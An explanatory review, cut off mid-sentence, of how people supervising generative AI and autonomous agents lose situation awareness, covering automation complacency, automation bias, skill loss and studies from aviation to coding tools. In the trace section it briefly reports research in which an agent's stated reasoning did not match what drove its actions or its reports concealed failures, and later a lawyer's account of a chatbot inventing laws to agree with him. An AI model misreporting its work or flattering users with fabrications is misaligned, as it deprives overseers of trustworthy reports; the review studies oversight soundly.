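# Out-of-the-loop effects when people supervise generative AI and autonomous agents

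## What it means to be out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop effect occurs when someone who supervises an automated task detects failures and recovers from them more slowly or less well than if they had been doing the task themselves. Researchers described it in aircraft and industrial plants decades before it reached office work. It is now also relevant to people who supervise generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content in response to instructions. Some of these systems are agents, which use a generative model to plan and carry out several steps with tools, such as editing files or running commands.

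Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to change the shop's code so that customers receive refunds in the currency they paid in, then goes to a meeting. Twenty minutes later she sees a message that six files have changed and all tests passed, and she must decide whether the result is right. It is nearly right, but the new code converts each refund at the exchange rate on the day of the refund, while the shop's terms specify the rate on the day of purchase. No test covers a purchase from an earlier day. This is a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the existing checks. If she had written the change herself, she would have had to think about which of the two dates to use, but in the agent's code she sees a finished line with the date already chosen.

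The programmer lacks situation awareness, which has three levels. Perception is knowing what is happening in a task, in this case that the agent edited the currency file. Comprehension is knowing what the edit means, which is that refunds now follow a different date. Projection is knowing what will happen next, which is that customers with older purchases will get the wrong amount once the code goes live. A person can have the lower levels without the higher ones, so the programmer may understand the changed line and still not foresee that customers will complain.

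The out-of-the-loop effect is defined by comparison with how a person would have done the work herself. If a programmer would have chosen the same wrong date without the AI, being out of the loop did not cause the mistake. People can also detect a failure quickly but be slow to recover from it. Training slides from SA Technologies, a human-factors company, separate detecting that a system has failed from understanding the state it is in. A customer's complaint may alert the programmer within a day of release, but she may then need a week to find the cause in code she never wrote.

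The word "loop" has an older and a newer use, and they conflict. An article in the aviation-safety magazine HindSight (2024) equates being in the loop with having direct control of the machine. People who write about AI use "human in the loop" more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. The programmer is in the loop in this newer sense, since nothing goes live without her click, but in the older sense she left it when she went to her meeting. Either way, she is the overseer, the person whose job is to monitor, judge, correct or stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the overseer of an agent is often also its user, busy with a goal of her own.

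### What the overseer has to look at

Most agents contain a large language model, which produces text one fragment at a time, usually selecting each fragment partly at random. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, define an agent as the model together with its memory, its tools and a control loop that carries it from step to step. They use "deployed system" for the agents together with their operators and the organisation around them. The programmer may know a model well from months of chatting with it but still have little idea what it will do with access to her files.

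Because of the element of chance, an agent is usually non-deterministic, meaning it can behave differently when given the same instruction again. The variation may be slight in a single answer, but it matters more over a chain of steps because, as Richard and colleagues point out, each output becomes the next input, and an early difference can change everything after it. For example, if each step had a hypothetical 95 per cent chance of going as it did last time, provided that all the earlier steps did, a twenty-step run would repeat itself exactly about 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). An agent that keeps a memory between sessions can also change from one week to the next without any announced update. A programmer can therefore learn something about today's run from a good run last week, but less than a plant operator learns about a valve by watching it for a year.

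The overseer can consult the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, results and commentary that the software shows her. (A tool call is an instruction from the model to another program, for instance to run the tests.) She hopes to learn the task state from it, meaning what has been done, what has changed, what remains and what is uncertain at a given moment. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this is laborious because the material is dense, appears quickly and is scattered across components that can change or disappear. It includes the model's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it selected and the inputs it passed to them, and its exchanges with other modules.

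Some parts of an agent's record deserve more trust than others. The model that did the work also writes the commentary, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what drove its actions, or its reports concealed failures. The raw output of a test run is better evidence than the model's description of it, but a hurried reader will usually see the description first.

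### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why supervision goes wrong is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants and flight decks. It describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody may have planned any support. The operator typically still has to monitor the automatic system and, in the rare and difficult cases when it fails, take over or call someone who can.

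Taking over requires practice, and automation has removed the opportunities to get it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades with disuse, so a former expert who has spent a long time monitoring may take over as a novice. By then something has usually gone wrong, and the job calls for more skill than average. Knowledge also depends on use. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, which classroom instruction without exercises does not replace. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

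Skill alone would not be enough, because an operator in active control also keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the current state of the process, rather than raw readings. Bainbridge calls this working storage, and it takes time to build up. She notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must intervene at once in an automated plant has not had that time and acts on minimal information.

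Bainbridge thinks it is humanly impossible for an operator to keep watch for rare faults, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor for faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (A later idea, the cognitive forcing function, is a design that makes a person think about a decision before accepting the system's answer.) If the plant uses a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, then even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear on what grounds she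 should overrule them.

Bainbridge concludes from this that automation paradoxically gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control can do. So the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators no longer get practice from their ordinary work.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument that draws on other people's studies, and part of it depends on urgency. A chemical plant keeps running while the operator thinks, whereas a programmer reviewing the refund code can take as long as her employer allows. Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, so this part of her argument applies weakly to finished code and more strongly to an agent that sends payments or deletes records as it works. Her point about practice doesn't depend on urgency, because someone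 who never writes refund logic gets no practice in it, however long she has for the review. Mitchell and colleagues rely on this point when they extend the argument to agents, though theirs is a position paper and they describe the evidence as emerging.

### Four ways to miss the same defect

Suppose the programmer accepts the change and the shop sends out wrong refunds. The incident report will record that a human reviewed the code, but probably not why the review failed. There are at least four possible explanations, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish.

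She may not have known the task state. The closing message did not mention exchange rates, and although she was careful and competent, she focused on the payment screen, where she assumed the change was, and looked in the wrong file. An experimenter could test for this by stopping people before the review and asking them what the agent changed, what it left undone and what is doubtful. Half of them would then get an accurate account of the run. If those people find the defect and the others do not, not knowing the task state was at least part of the problem.

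The programmer may also have known where to look but not checked, because the last forty changes had been fine and two other jobs were waiting. This is automation complacency, which means checking a system less when it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on older systems, links it to multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Researchers can look for it by recording what people open and for how long, after a run of good results and after a patchy one, both when they are busy and when they are not. It is reasonable to check a reliable system less than an unreliable one, since checking both equally wastes time. Whether the programmer checked too little depends on how often the agent errs and how much a wrong refund costs.

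In automation bias, a person follows a system's output instead of seeking or weighing evidence herself. The programmer would have shown this bias if she had opened the file and remembered that the shop's terms mention the day of purchase, but then accepted the agent's comment that refund-day rates are standard practice. Researchers can test for the bias by comparing people who get wrong output with people who get none. In this example, one group would get the code, the terms and the mistaken comment, and the other would get only the code and the terms. If the first group did worse, the comment misled them.

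*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, uses a related contrast to separate bias from complacency. It looks at the first failure after a long period of correct functioning, and treats incorrect advice as the trigger for bias and missing advice as the sign of complacency. This contrast is harder to apply to agents. The statement "All tests passed" was true, and the damage came from the lack of any warning that the tests ignored older purchases, but the programmer may well have treated the statement as advice to accept. The 2010 review notes that researchers had typically considered complacency and bias separately, and proposes one model to explain both. The two may be less distinct than their definitions suggest.

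Loss of skill is a separate problem. The programmer knows what changed, reads every line and distrusts the agent, but still doesn't see that the choice of date matters, because she last wrote payment code three years ago. A test can isolate this by giving her full information, ample time and no AI output to follow. If she still fails, she lacks the skill. Showing that she lost it also requires an earlier measurement, since a colleague who never learned payment code would fail the same test.

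A detection rate, the share of actual errors or dangerous actions that an overseer catches, does not on its own show which of these cases applies. This matters because they need different remedies. A good summary of the run helps someone who did not know the task state, does nothing for someone who has forgotten how refunds work, and may make matters worse for someone inclined to follow whatever the system displays. The causes also reinforce each other. A person who checks less knows less about the task state, and after enough years she also becomes less skilled at checking.

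### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

The programmer chose to review a finished result. She could have supervised the same run in two other ways, each requiring her to do something different.

With step-by-step approval, the agent stops before an action and waits for the supervisor's permission. This lets the supervisor prevent harm, but it requires a kind of awareness that is largely projection, or predicting what will happen if the command runs. The request shows only one command, which makes sense only as part of a plan. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. After many requests, people become less attentive to what they are approving, a decline known as approval fatigue.

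When a supervisor monitors an agent and can stop it, the agent proceeds unless she intervenes, so a lapse of attention has the same effect as approval. If she can keep up with the agent's trace, she may catch a mistake early, while little depends on it. She also has to know what a stop would leave behind, such as three of six files edited or a payment already sent. Bainbridge similarly distinguishes processes that operators can simply shut down from those they must stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight.

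An overseer who reviews the result after the run does not have to watch the agent work and can take time to think. However, the overseer has to reconstruct the task state from the trace and the product, and by then the agent's actions have already affected the outside world. This is usually tolerable for code that awaits release, but a review cannot restore a deleted customer database that has no backup.

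In practice, arrangements mix these forms. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that designers traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine, and that intermediate levels were discussed more recently as a way to keep operators involved. A programmer might likewise let an agent read files freely, require permission for deletions and review everything else at the end. If the agent then asks for permission in the third minute of her meeting, it waits for seventeen minutes, which gives her a reason to turn off the requests next time. Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not by itself establish human oversight, because opacity, adaptation and delegation erode the operator's understanding of the system and leave her less time to intervene. They do not measure the extent of that erosion, and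 say that doing so requires studies of people working with these systems.

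## Which findings from older automation should carry over

Most experiments on the out-of-the-loop effect used simulated aircraft or control panels. Whether their findings carry over to a coding agent depends on how similar the conditions are, not on how similar the equipment is. An effect that appeared only when people had other work to do should reappear when a programmer supervises an agent while doing other work. A finding that depended on a process nobody could stop is a poor guide to how people check a draft that doesn't change while they read it.

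### Deciding what to do after an expert system fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying rules drawn from specialists. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris suggest that trouble after such a failure may come from lost skill, lapses of vigilance, complacency, a change in the feedback people receive, and a shift from working something out to passively taking it in.

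People clearly become more passive when they supervise generative AI, as the programmer did when she read a refund line whose date the agent had already chosen. So if the agent stops after editing three of the six files, she will probably take longer to decide what to do next than a colleague who had written those three files.

The delay does little harm if the code has not gone live. Decision time also measures recovery, so it does not show whether people would notice an unannounced failure. For most chatbot users, noticing a failure is harder than recovering from it.

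### Steady automation and missed faults

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on noticing, with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first, in which 24 adults flew a simple simulated aircraft on a computer screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges.

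A gauge's pointer shifted away from the middle of its scale sixteen times every ten minutes. If the software detected this fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

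Some participants used software that caught faults at a constant rate. For half of them it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 per cent), and for the other half it caught nine (56.25 per cent). For the remaining participants, the software alternated between those two rates from one block to the next. Over two consecutive blocks, the alternating software missed nine faults, which is also the average number missed by the constant-rate software. A difference between the groups therefore could not come from one group having more missed faults to find.

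The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next eleven, people with alternating software caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while that of people with steady software stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last twenty minutes to imitate a total breakdown. People who had worked with steady software then improved but still did not reach the others' level.

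Among people whose software had constant reliability, those whose software caught 87.5 per cent of faults did about as well as those whose software caught 56.25 per cent. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, though with 24 people in four groups, the study could have missed a modest difference. Taken at face value, the result means that constant reliability made people less vigilant even when that reliability was low. Parasuraman and colleagues draw their explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her account, people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way again. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage this.

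The 1993 paper found complacency only when people had manual work to do alongside monitoring, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability was steady. The complacency Parasuraman and colleagues measured also required steady automation, and it took about twenty minutes to appear.

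A programmer with two other jobs waiting has the competing work, but it is harder to say whether the agent she supervises is steady. Its quality may vary from task to task, good on payment screens and bad on currency rules, and that ought to keep her alert. But the participants could see a pointer in the wrong place and learn that the software had become less reliable, whereas the programmer may not discover a wrong exchange rate for months, if ever. An erratic agent whose errors stay hidden will look steady, and she will probably respond to it as if it were.

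The reassuring result from the single-task experiment carries over less well. In that experiment, anyone who looked at the right gauge could see that the pointer was off centre, so paying attention was nearly enough to notice a failure. It isn't enough to catch the wrong date in the refund code, because the date looks reasonable until someone compares it with the shop's terms. Giving the programmer no other tasks should therefore prevent complacency, but the programmer may still miss the defect.

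The 1992 report also describes an experiment that found no significant loss of performance when people took back a task that had been automated. Of another 24 people, 18 did the same three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten, and then took it back, repeating the cycle four times. The other six did all three tasks by hand throughout. The report leaves open whether longer absences would hurt performance. The participants had done the task themselves only ten minutes earlier, so the result is reassuring for a programmer who alternates between writing and delegating code within an afternoon, but not for one who has delegated her payment code since last year.

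While a task was automated, the software occasionally behaved a little oddly, for example by letting the target drift, and participants had to report these oddities from memory afterwards. They reported 50 per cent of them for the joystick task, 40 per cent for the gauges and 25 per cent for fuel management, the most complex of the three. Reports from memory are a rough measure, but this order is what we would expect if people supervise complex work less well than simple work.

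### More automation, and what it costs when it fails

The 1999 study *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* used a simulated control task with thirty people to test whether people get worse at handling failures as more of a task is automated. Automating the carrying out of chosen actions improved results while everything worked, but when the automation failed, people who no longer carried out the actions recovered less well.

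Designers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would avoid this loss. But according to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), few studies had systematically tested the effect of the degree of automation, and their results were somewhat mixed.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They defined the degree of automation by how late in the work the machine takes part and how much it does at each stage. An agent takes part early if it finds the files dealing with refunds, and at every stage if it also explains them, proposes a change and makes that change. Across the experiments, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed.

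Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how often failures occur. Suppose that handing over more of the work saves *g* minutes on a run that goes well and adds *L* minutes on a run that goes wrong, and that a share *p* of runs go wrong. The handover saves time on average as long as (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently, *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the programmer saves 20 minutes on each good run and loses five hours on each bad one, she saves time overall only if fewer than one run in sixteen goes wrong. When defects are silent, she does not know *p* and will tend to underestimate it, because she counts runs whose faults she missed as good.

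### The objection from process control

Some specialists in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have criticised the idea that performance depends on the degree of automation. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises an article by David Kaber, one of the two researchers behind the 1999 study, and other specialists' commentaries on it. One criticism Kaber discusses is that scales of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Another is that they do not address the question a designer needs to answer.

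Jamieson and Skraaning study process control, the running of industrial plants. In realistic work of that kind, they did not find the trade-off in which automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when it fails. In their response to Kaber, they accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their 18 studies by reasonable criteria, but they question how strongly such studies support predictions about complex workplaces. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind and not just in degree. In their view, a complex system behaves in ways that nobody could derive from its parts, so researchers cannot deduce from a simple simulation how people will perform in a control room. They would rather draw design principles from observations of complex work.

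In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model against Kaber. He argues that designers can simplify or elaborate the model, and that either change would meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness. Endsley also defends the framework in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (2018). These replies concern whether the model helps designers, which it might do even if the losses were small in a real plant.

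The absence of a trade-off in realistic work should be interpreted cautiously. The loss appears when automation fails and someone has to cope, so a trial could not reveal it if the automation kept working or failed in a way that demanded little of the operators. Experienced crews also have procedures, alarms and colleagues that a student at a simulator lacks, and these might prevent the loss even if the psychology behind it is right.

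The objection is a strong one for AI, because a software project resembles a control room more than it resembles four gauges. It has many interacting parts, several people who know different things about it, and no fixed list of possible faults. Richard and colleagues similarly argue that introducing a military agent changes who decides what, who exchanges information with whom and who knows what, and that tests of a single agent in isolation do not reveal those effects. It would therefore be unwise to apply the size of any loss from the 18 experiments to a software team. It is still reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction, provided that someone tests for it.

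### Cockpit, running agent and chatbot draft

An airliner's cockpit, a running agent and a chatbot's draft differ in most of the conditions that the older findings depended on.

| Condition | Cockpit | Running agent | Chatbot draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the process move on by itself? | Yes, the aircraft keeps flying | Yes, until the agent finishes or waits for permission | No |
| Can the person pause it? | No, she can only take over | Usually, but actions already taken remain | There is nothing to pause |
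| Where does time pressure come from? | The flight itself | The agent's speed, and deadlines | Deadlines |
| Are failures rare or visible? | Rare, and instruments often show them | Frequency varies by task, and many leave no sign | Frequency varies by task, and errors can read well |
| Was the overseer ever skilled? | Yes, through training and licensing | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Of the ways people supervise AI, reviewing a draft is the least like monitoring a cockpit. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a contract clause can reread it, look up the statute and take a break before deciding. Nothing gets worse in the meantime, so the findings about sudden takeover hardly apply to her. Two concerns still apply: she did not work out the clause herself, and she may have learned to skim after reading a hundred good ones.

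A running agent that edits a copy of the shop's code is like a long draft, but one that sends refunds to customers is closer to an aircraft. Agents that delegate to other agents are even closer to an aircraft because, according to Richard and colleagues, they increase the pace and scale of activity.

AI failures are harder to see than failures of cockpit automation. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects normally gets an alarm, and participants in the gauge experiment had a pointer to watch. A fluent paragraph containing a false figure has no such cue. AI may fail more often than aviation automation, which should help people stay alert, but only if they discover the failures.

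Experimenters studying older automation could compare supervising a task with doing it because their participants could do the task. But a marketing manager who asks an agent for a database query may never have written one. Her supervision may be very poor, yet she has lost nothing by delegating, since she could not have written the query herself. Keeping her in the loop would not help her much, and she would do better with a colleague who can read the query.

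### How far the "ironies" extend to generative AI

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) draws the most detailed parallel between the older research and generative AI. It reviews user studies, mainly of programming tools such as GitHub Copilot, and sorts the problems they found into four groups. People move from producing work to evaluating it, the tool rearranges their workflow in unhelpful ways, its suggestions interrupt them, and easy tasks become easier while hard ones become harder. The first of these bears most directly on being out of the loop.

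Their parallel about volume is convincing. They cite a study of stock traders who went from executing trades to monitoring them. The traders could not follow individual trades in real time, so they watched at a more general level. Interpreting what they saw took extra effort, and they missed more trades in the meantime. Copilot users who face many suggestions do something similar when they scan for keywords or control structures instead of reading the code. They are under time pressure because there is more output than they can read properly, even without an emergency like those in aviation.

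The claim that AI users lose situation awareness has weaker support. Simkute and colleagues rely mostly on users' own reports. Some programmers said they could not use their intuition about where a bug might be in generated code, and one felt they understood the code less well than code written by hand. These are good reasons to suspect a loss, but people can misjudge their own understanding. To measure awareness, an experimenter would have to ask users what the code does and what it will do next, then compare their answers with those of people who wrote the code themselves. Simkute and colleagues call for more research on situation awareness.

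Much of the evidence also concerns lost time rather than missed failures. In an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues that the paper cites, programmers using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocompletion, and were no faster when they succeeded, because checking and debugging the suggestions had become a bottleneck. This is almost the opposite of complacency, in which people save time by not checking. Both may happen, perhaps even to the same person, so evidence that checking is slow does not establish that people check too little.

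The fact that an agent behaves differently from one run to the next does not by itself show that people will supervise it worse, and it might keep them on their guard if they can see the variation. Simkute and colleagues report that air traffic controllers could not monitor unreliable automation effectively and detected conflicts between aircraft better without it. They suggest that the non-determinism of generative AI makes evaluation harder in the same way. In the gauge experiment, however, people were better at catching what the software missed when its reliability changed. These results are compatible because the gauge experiment compared two kinds of automation, while the air traffic control finding compares automation with none.

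Most of the tools in the review offer suggestions while a person works. A programmer who accepts three lines from Copilot is still writing the program around them, and the paper acknowledges that writing instructions for the tool is also a form of production. An agent that works alone for twenty minutes removes the programmer from the task more thoroughly, so the paper's comparison with automated plants may fit agents better than it fits the tools reviewed.

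*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) draws a similar parallel between the ironies of automation and the difficulties of modern AI. According to Simkute and colleagues, Endsley takes a high-level view that covers generative and other AI together, while they focus on specific problems recorded in user studies. A broad view helps show that a problem recurs, but it is less useful for predicting where, because AI systems vary so much. A program that labels an X-ray and an agent that rewrites six files differ in nearly every row of the table above.

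### Predictions for people who use AI

If Endsley and Kiris's finding carries over, people who delegate should be slower to take over unfinished work. An experimenter could have some programmers write the first half of a change and others assign it to an agent, then withdraw the agent and ask everyone to finish by hand. The programmers who delegated should take longer to make a correct next decision, and those who describe the state of the code least accurately should take longest. If the programmers who delegated describe the code as well as the others but are still slower, something other than poor situation awareness is slowing them. The gap should be small after ten minutes of delegation and grow over a few months.

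An experiment could test the finding about steadiness more sharply. Two groups would check sixty AI-written summaries, twelve of which contain a mistake. One group would see two mistakes in every set of ten, while the other would see sets that alternate between one mistake and three. After each set, the experimenter would tell everyone which mistakes they missed. If both groups have other work to do at the same time, the group with alternating sets should catch more mistakes. The difference should disappear without the other work and shrink without the feedback. If it stays just as large without feedback, the idea that hidden errors make an erratic system look steady would be wrong.

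Undivided attention should help with some mistakes much more than others. A reviewer with no other tasks should catch nearly every failed test that appears plainly in an agent's trace. She should catch far fewer defects like the refund date, which she can recognise only by comparing the code with a document she has no reason to open. If full attention raised both detection rates equally, complacency would explain more of the missed defects in AI output than the comparison with gauges suggests.

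If the trade-off that Onnasch and colleagues found carries over, a team that delegates more stages of its work to AI will do better when the AI works properly and worse when it fails. To meet Jamieson and Skraaning's objection, researchers would have to test this with experienced staff on their own projects and plant failures serious enough that somebody must step in. If the team's results improve when the AI works properly and it handles failures as well as before, the trade-off does not carry over to that kind of work.

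Researchers could test whether people recover poorly from an agent's faults because they are short of time or because they don't understand the task well enough. They could plant the same fault in each run and let some people pause the agent for as long as they like, while others must respond as it keeps working. If people who can pause recover as well as people who did the work themselves, time pressure was the main problem, and it poses little risk to chatbot users. If they still recover worse, they lack knowledge of the task that unlimited time did not supply.

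## How knowledge work shifts from producing to checking

A person may check a chatbot's draft badly because she doesn't know what she would have learned by writing it. Time pressure often isn't the cause, since nobody has to take over a draft in a hurry. Suppose an analyst at a bicycle maker has to estimate how many electric cargo bikes will sell next year in a country new to the company. If she does the work herself, she finds a trade association's figure of 40,000 and a customs figure of 28,000, and discovers that the association also counts bikes leased to delivery firms. She considers projecting from growth since 2020 but decides against it because a subsidy ended last year. She takes the average price from a single press release, doesn't quite believe it, and makes a note to come back to it.

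If an AI system writes the memo, she gets the figure of 40,000 with a link. She can open any source the memo cites, but the memo doesn't list sources the system ignored or never found, so she can't tell from it that a lower figure exists. The options she would have rejected are harder to recover. The memo projects from growth since 2020, and she has to think of the subsidy herself while reading an argument that seems complete without it. The doubtful price is probably the hardest to recover, because it is stated as confidently as everything else. If she had written the draft herself, she would remember hesitating over the price and would check it first.

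She could ask the system which alternatives it considered and which figures are weakest. The answer may help, but it gives her more text to check, and it may be unreliable, as an agent's commentary on its own work may be.

Managers have always reviewed drafts they didn't write, but if a junior colleague wrote the memo, somebody in the office can answer questions about the customs figure. If the AI wrote it and the analyst skimmed it, nobody at the company knows why that figure is 40,000. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the phrase "cognitive debt". Some researchers mean a decline in one person's mental engagement and skill, while Storey means the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a software system. The second meaning also fits the memo.

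An analyst who writes the memo herself could still miss the subsidy, since she might copy the first number she finds. If she has covered the country for years, she already knows about the subsidy, no matter who writes the memo. She therefore probably loses the most by delegating unfamiliar work, because that is the work she would have learned the most from writing.

### Where workers say the effort goes

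In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of mental work, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, had taken more or less effort than without AI.

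Their explanations describe three shifts in effort. People spend less effort gathering information and more verifying it. They spend less on solving a problem and more on fitting the AI's response to their own situation. They also move from carrying out a task to what Lee and colleagues call stewardship, which means telling the AI what they want, steering it and judging the result while remaining accountable for the work. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to make things up to agree with him, so he lost time verifying its answers. Another participant found that fitting generated code to existing code took more effort than writing the new code would have.

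Most participants still felt that AI made the work easier. They reported less effort for comprehension in 79 per cent of the examples where it was relevant, and for evaluation in 55 per cent, the lowest share of the six activities. We would expect evaluation to rank last if work is moving towards checking. It is more surprising that evaluation felt easier in over half the examples, since checking is supposed to be the new burden. Lee and colleagues suggest that when effort drops, the AI may be supporting the same amount of thinking, or people may be handing the thinking over to it, thinking less, or confusing easier work with easier critical thinking.

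Participants said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or about 59 per cent. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds (model coefficient −0.69), so a 60 per cent chance of reporting critical thinking would fall to about 43 per cent. Participants reported more critical thinking when they were confident in their own ability to do the task or to evaluate the AI's output. General trust in generative AI had no detectable association with reported critical thinking once the statistical model included confidence about the particular task.

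People's reasons for not thinking critically included trust in the AI or reliance on it (83 of the 319 responses), the triviality of the task (55) and lack of time (44). One sales representative, who could be fired for missing a daily quota, used AI to save time and had little chance to think about the result. In 58 responses, people had trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. A reminder to think critically might help someone who trusts the AI too much, but it would do little for someone who can't tell whether a translation is right.

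The survey relies on self-report and did not inspect participants' drafts, so it cannot show whether people who reported less thinking missed more errors. An expert who reads a paragraph once and sees that it is sound may report little effort, and so may someone who barely reads it. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically, particularly when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. They also say their analysis does not establish causation. An easy task could make people confident in the AI and also give them less to think about. People could also become confident in the AI because they had checked its earlier answers carefully and found nothing wrong.

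### Remembering one's own essay

An experiment on essay writing comes closer to measuring what people fail to learn when they don't write. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) assigned 54 people to three groups of 18, which wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools for three sessions. Afterwards, people who had used ChatGPT had trouble quoting accurately from their own essays. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

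Kosmyna and colleagues conclude that relying on these tools may harm cognition. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) object that this doesn't fit the group who used a search engine, who also relied on a tool but whose ability to quote their own essays did not differ significantly from that of unaided writers. One explanation is that they looked things up but still composed their own sentences. If so, the analyst would lose little by letting software find her sources and more by letting it write the argument. The experiment did not test that explanation, and with 18 people in each group it could easily have missed a real difference between searching and writing unaided.

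Quoting is a poor measure of understanding. The analyst might forget every sentence of her memo and still know why she rejected the association's figure. Stanković and colleagues make a similar point, and add that sentences written by AI may be more complex and so harder to recite. The researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the results.

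The sample is small for the number of comparisons. Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that the preprint reports contradictory results for the fourth session. In one part, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided scored higher for accurate quotation, while in another part, those who had switched the other way did. Until the researchers resolve this, readers can't tell from the fourth session whether the difficulty with quoting persists after people stop using ChatGPT.

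Much of the public attention went to the brain recordings, in which ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity (statistical links between electrical signals from different parts of the scalp). Kosmyna cautions in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Connectivity also doesn't show whether a person would notice a wrong figure in her essay. To test that, an experimenter would have to plant errors in the essays and ask the people who submitted them to find the errors.

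### Accepting wrong answers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic tasks, some of them with help from GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also included a business problem that they expected to be too hard for GPT-4. On that problem, 84 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 71 per cent of those with GPT-4 alone and 60 per cent of those who also received an overview of how to write prompts.

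The consultants with AI spent less time on this problem and wrote more coherent answers. Coherence ratings averaged 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with AI alone and 7.3 with AI and the overview. A manager who judged the answers by coherence would have preferred the group that was wrong most often. The difference in correctness between the two AI groups may be due to chance, since each had only about 120 people, but the overview did not protect consultants from wrong answers.

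These percentages are out of date because they depend on what one model could not do in 2023. The paper calls the frontier of what AI does well "jagged" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it, and predicts that the frontier will keep moving.

Shaw and Nave (2026) avoid this problem in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by deciding in advance when the AI will be wrong. Their preprint reports three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people each tried to solve seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. An example of the type, from Gizmodo, asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. Many people want to say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants with access to AI could consult or ignore a chatbot beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about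 half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, with a short justification either way.

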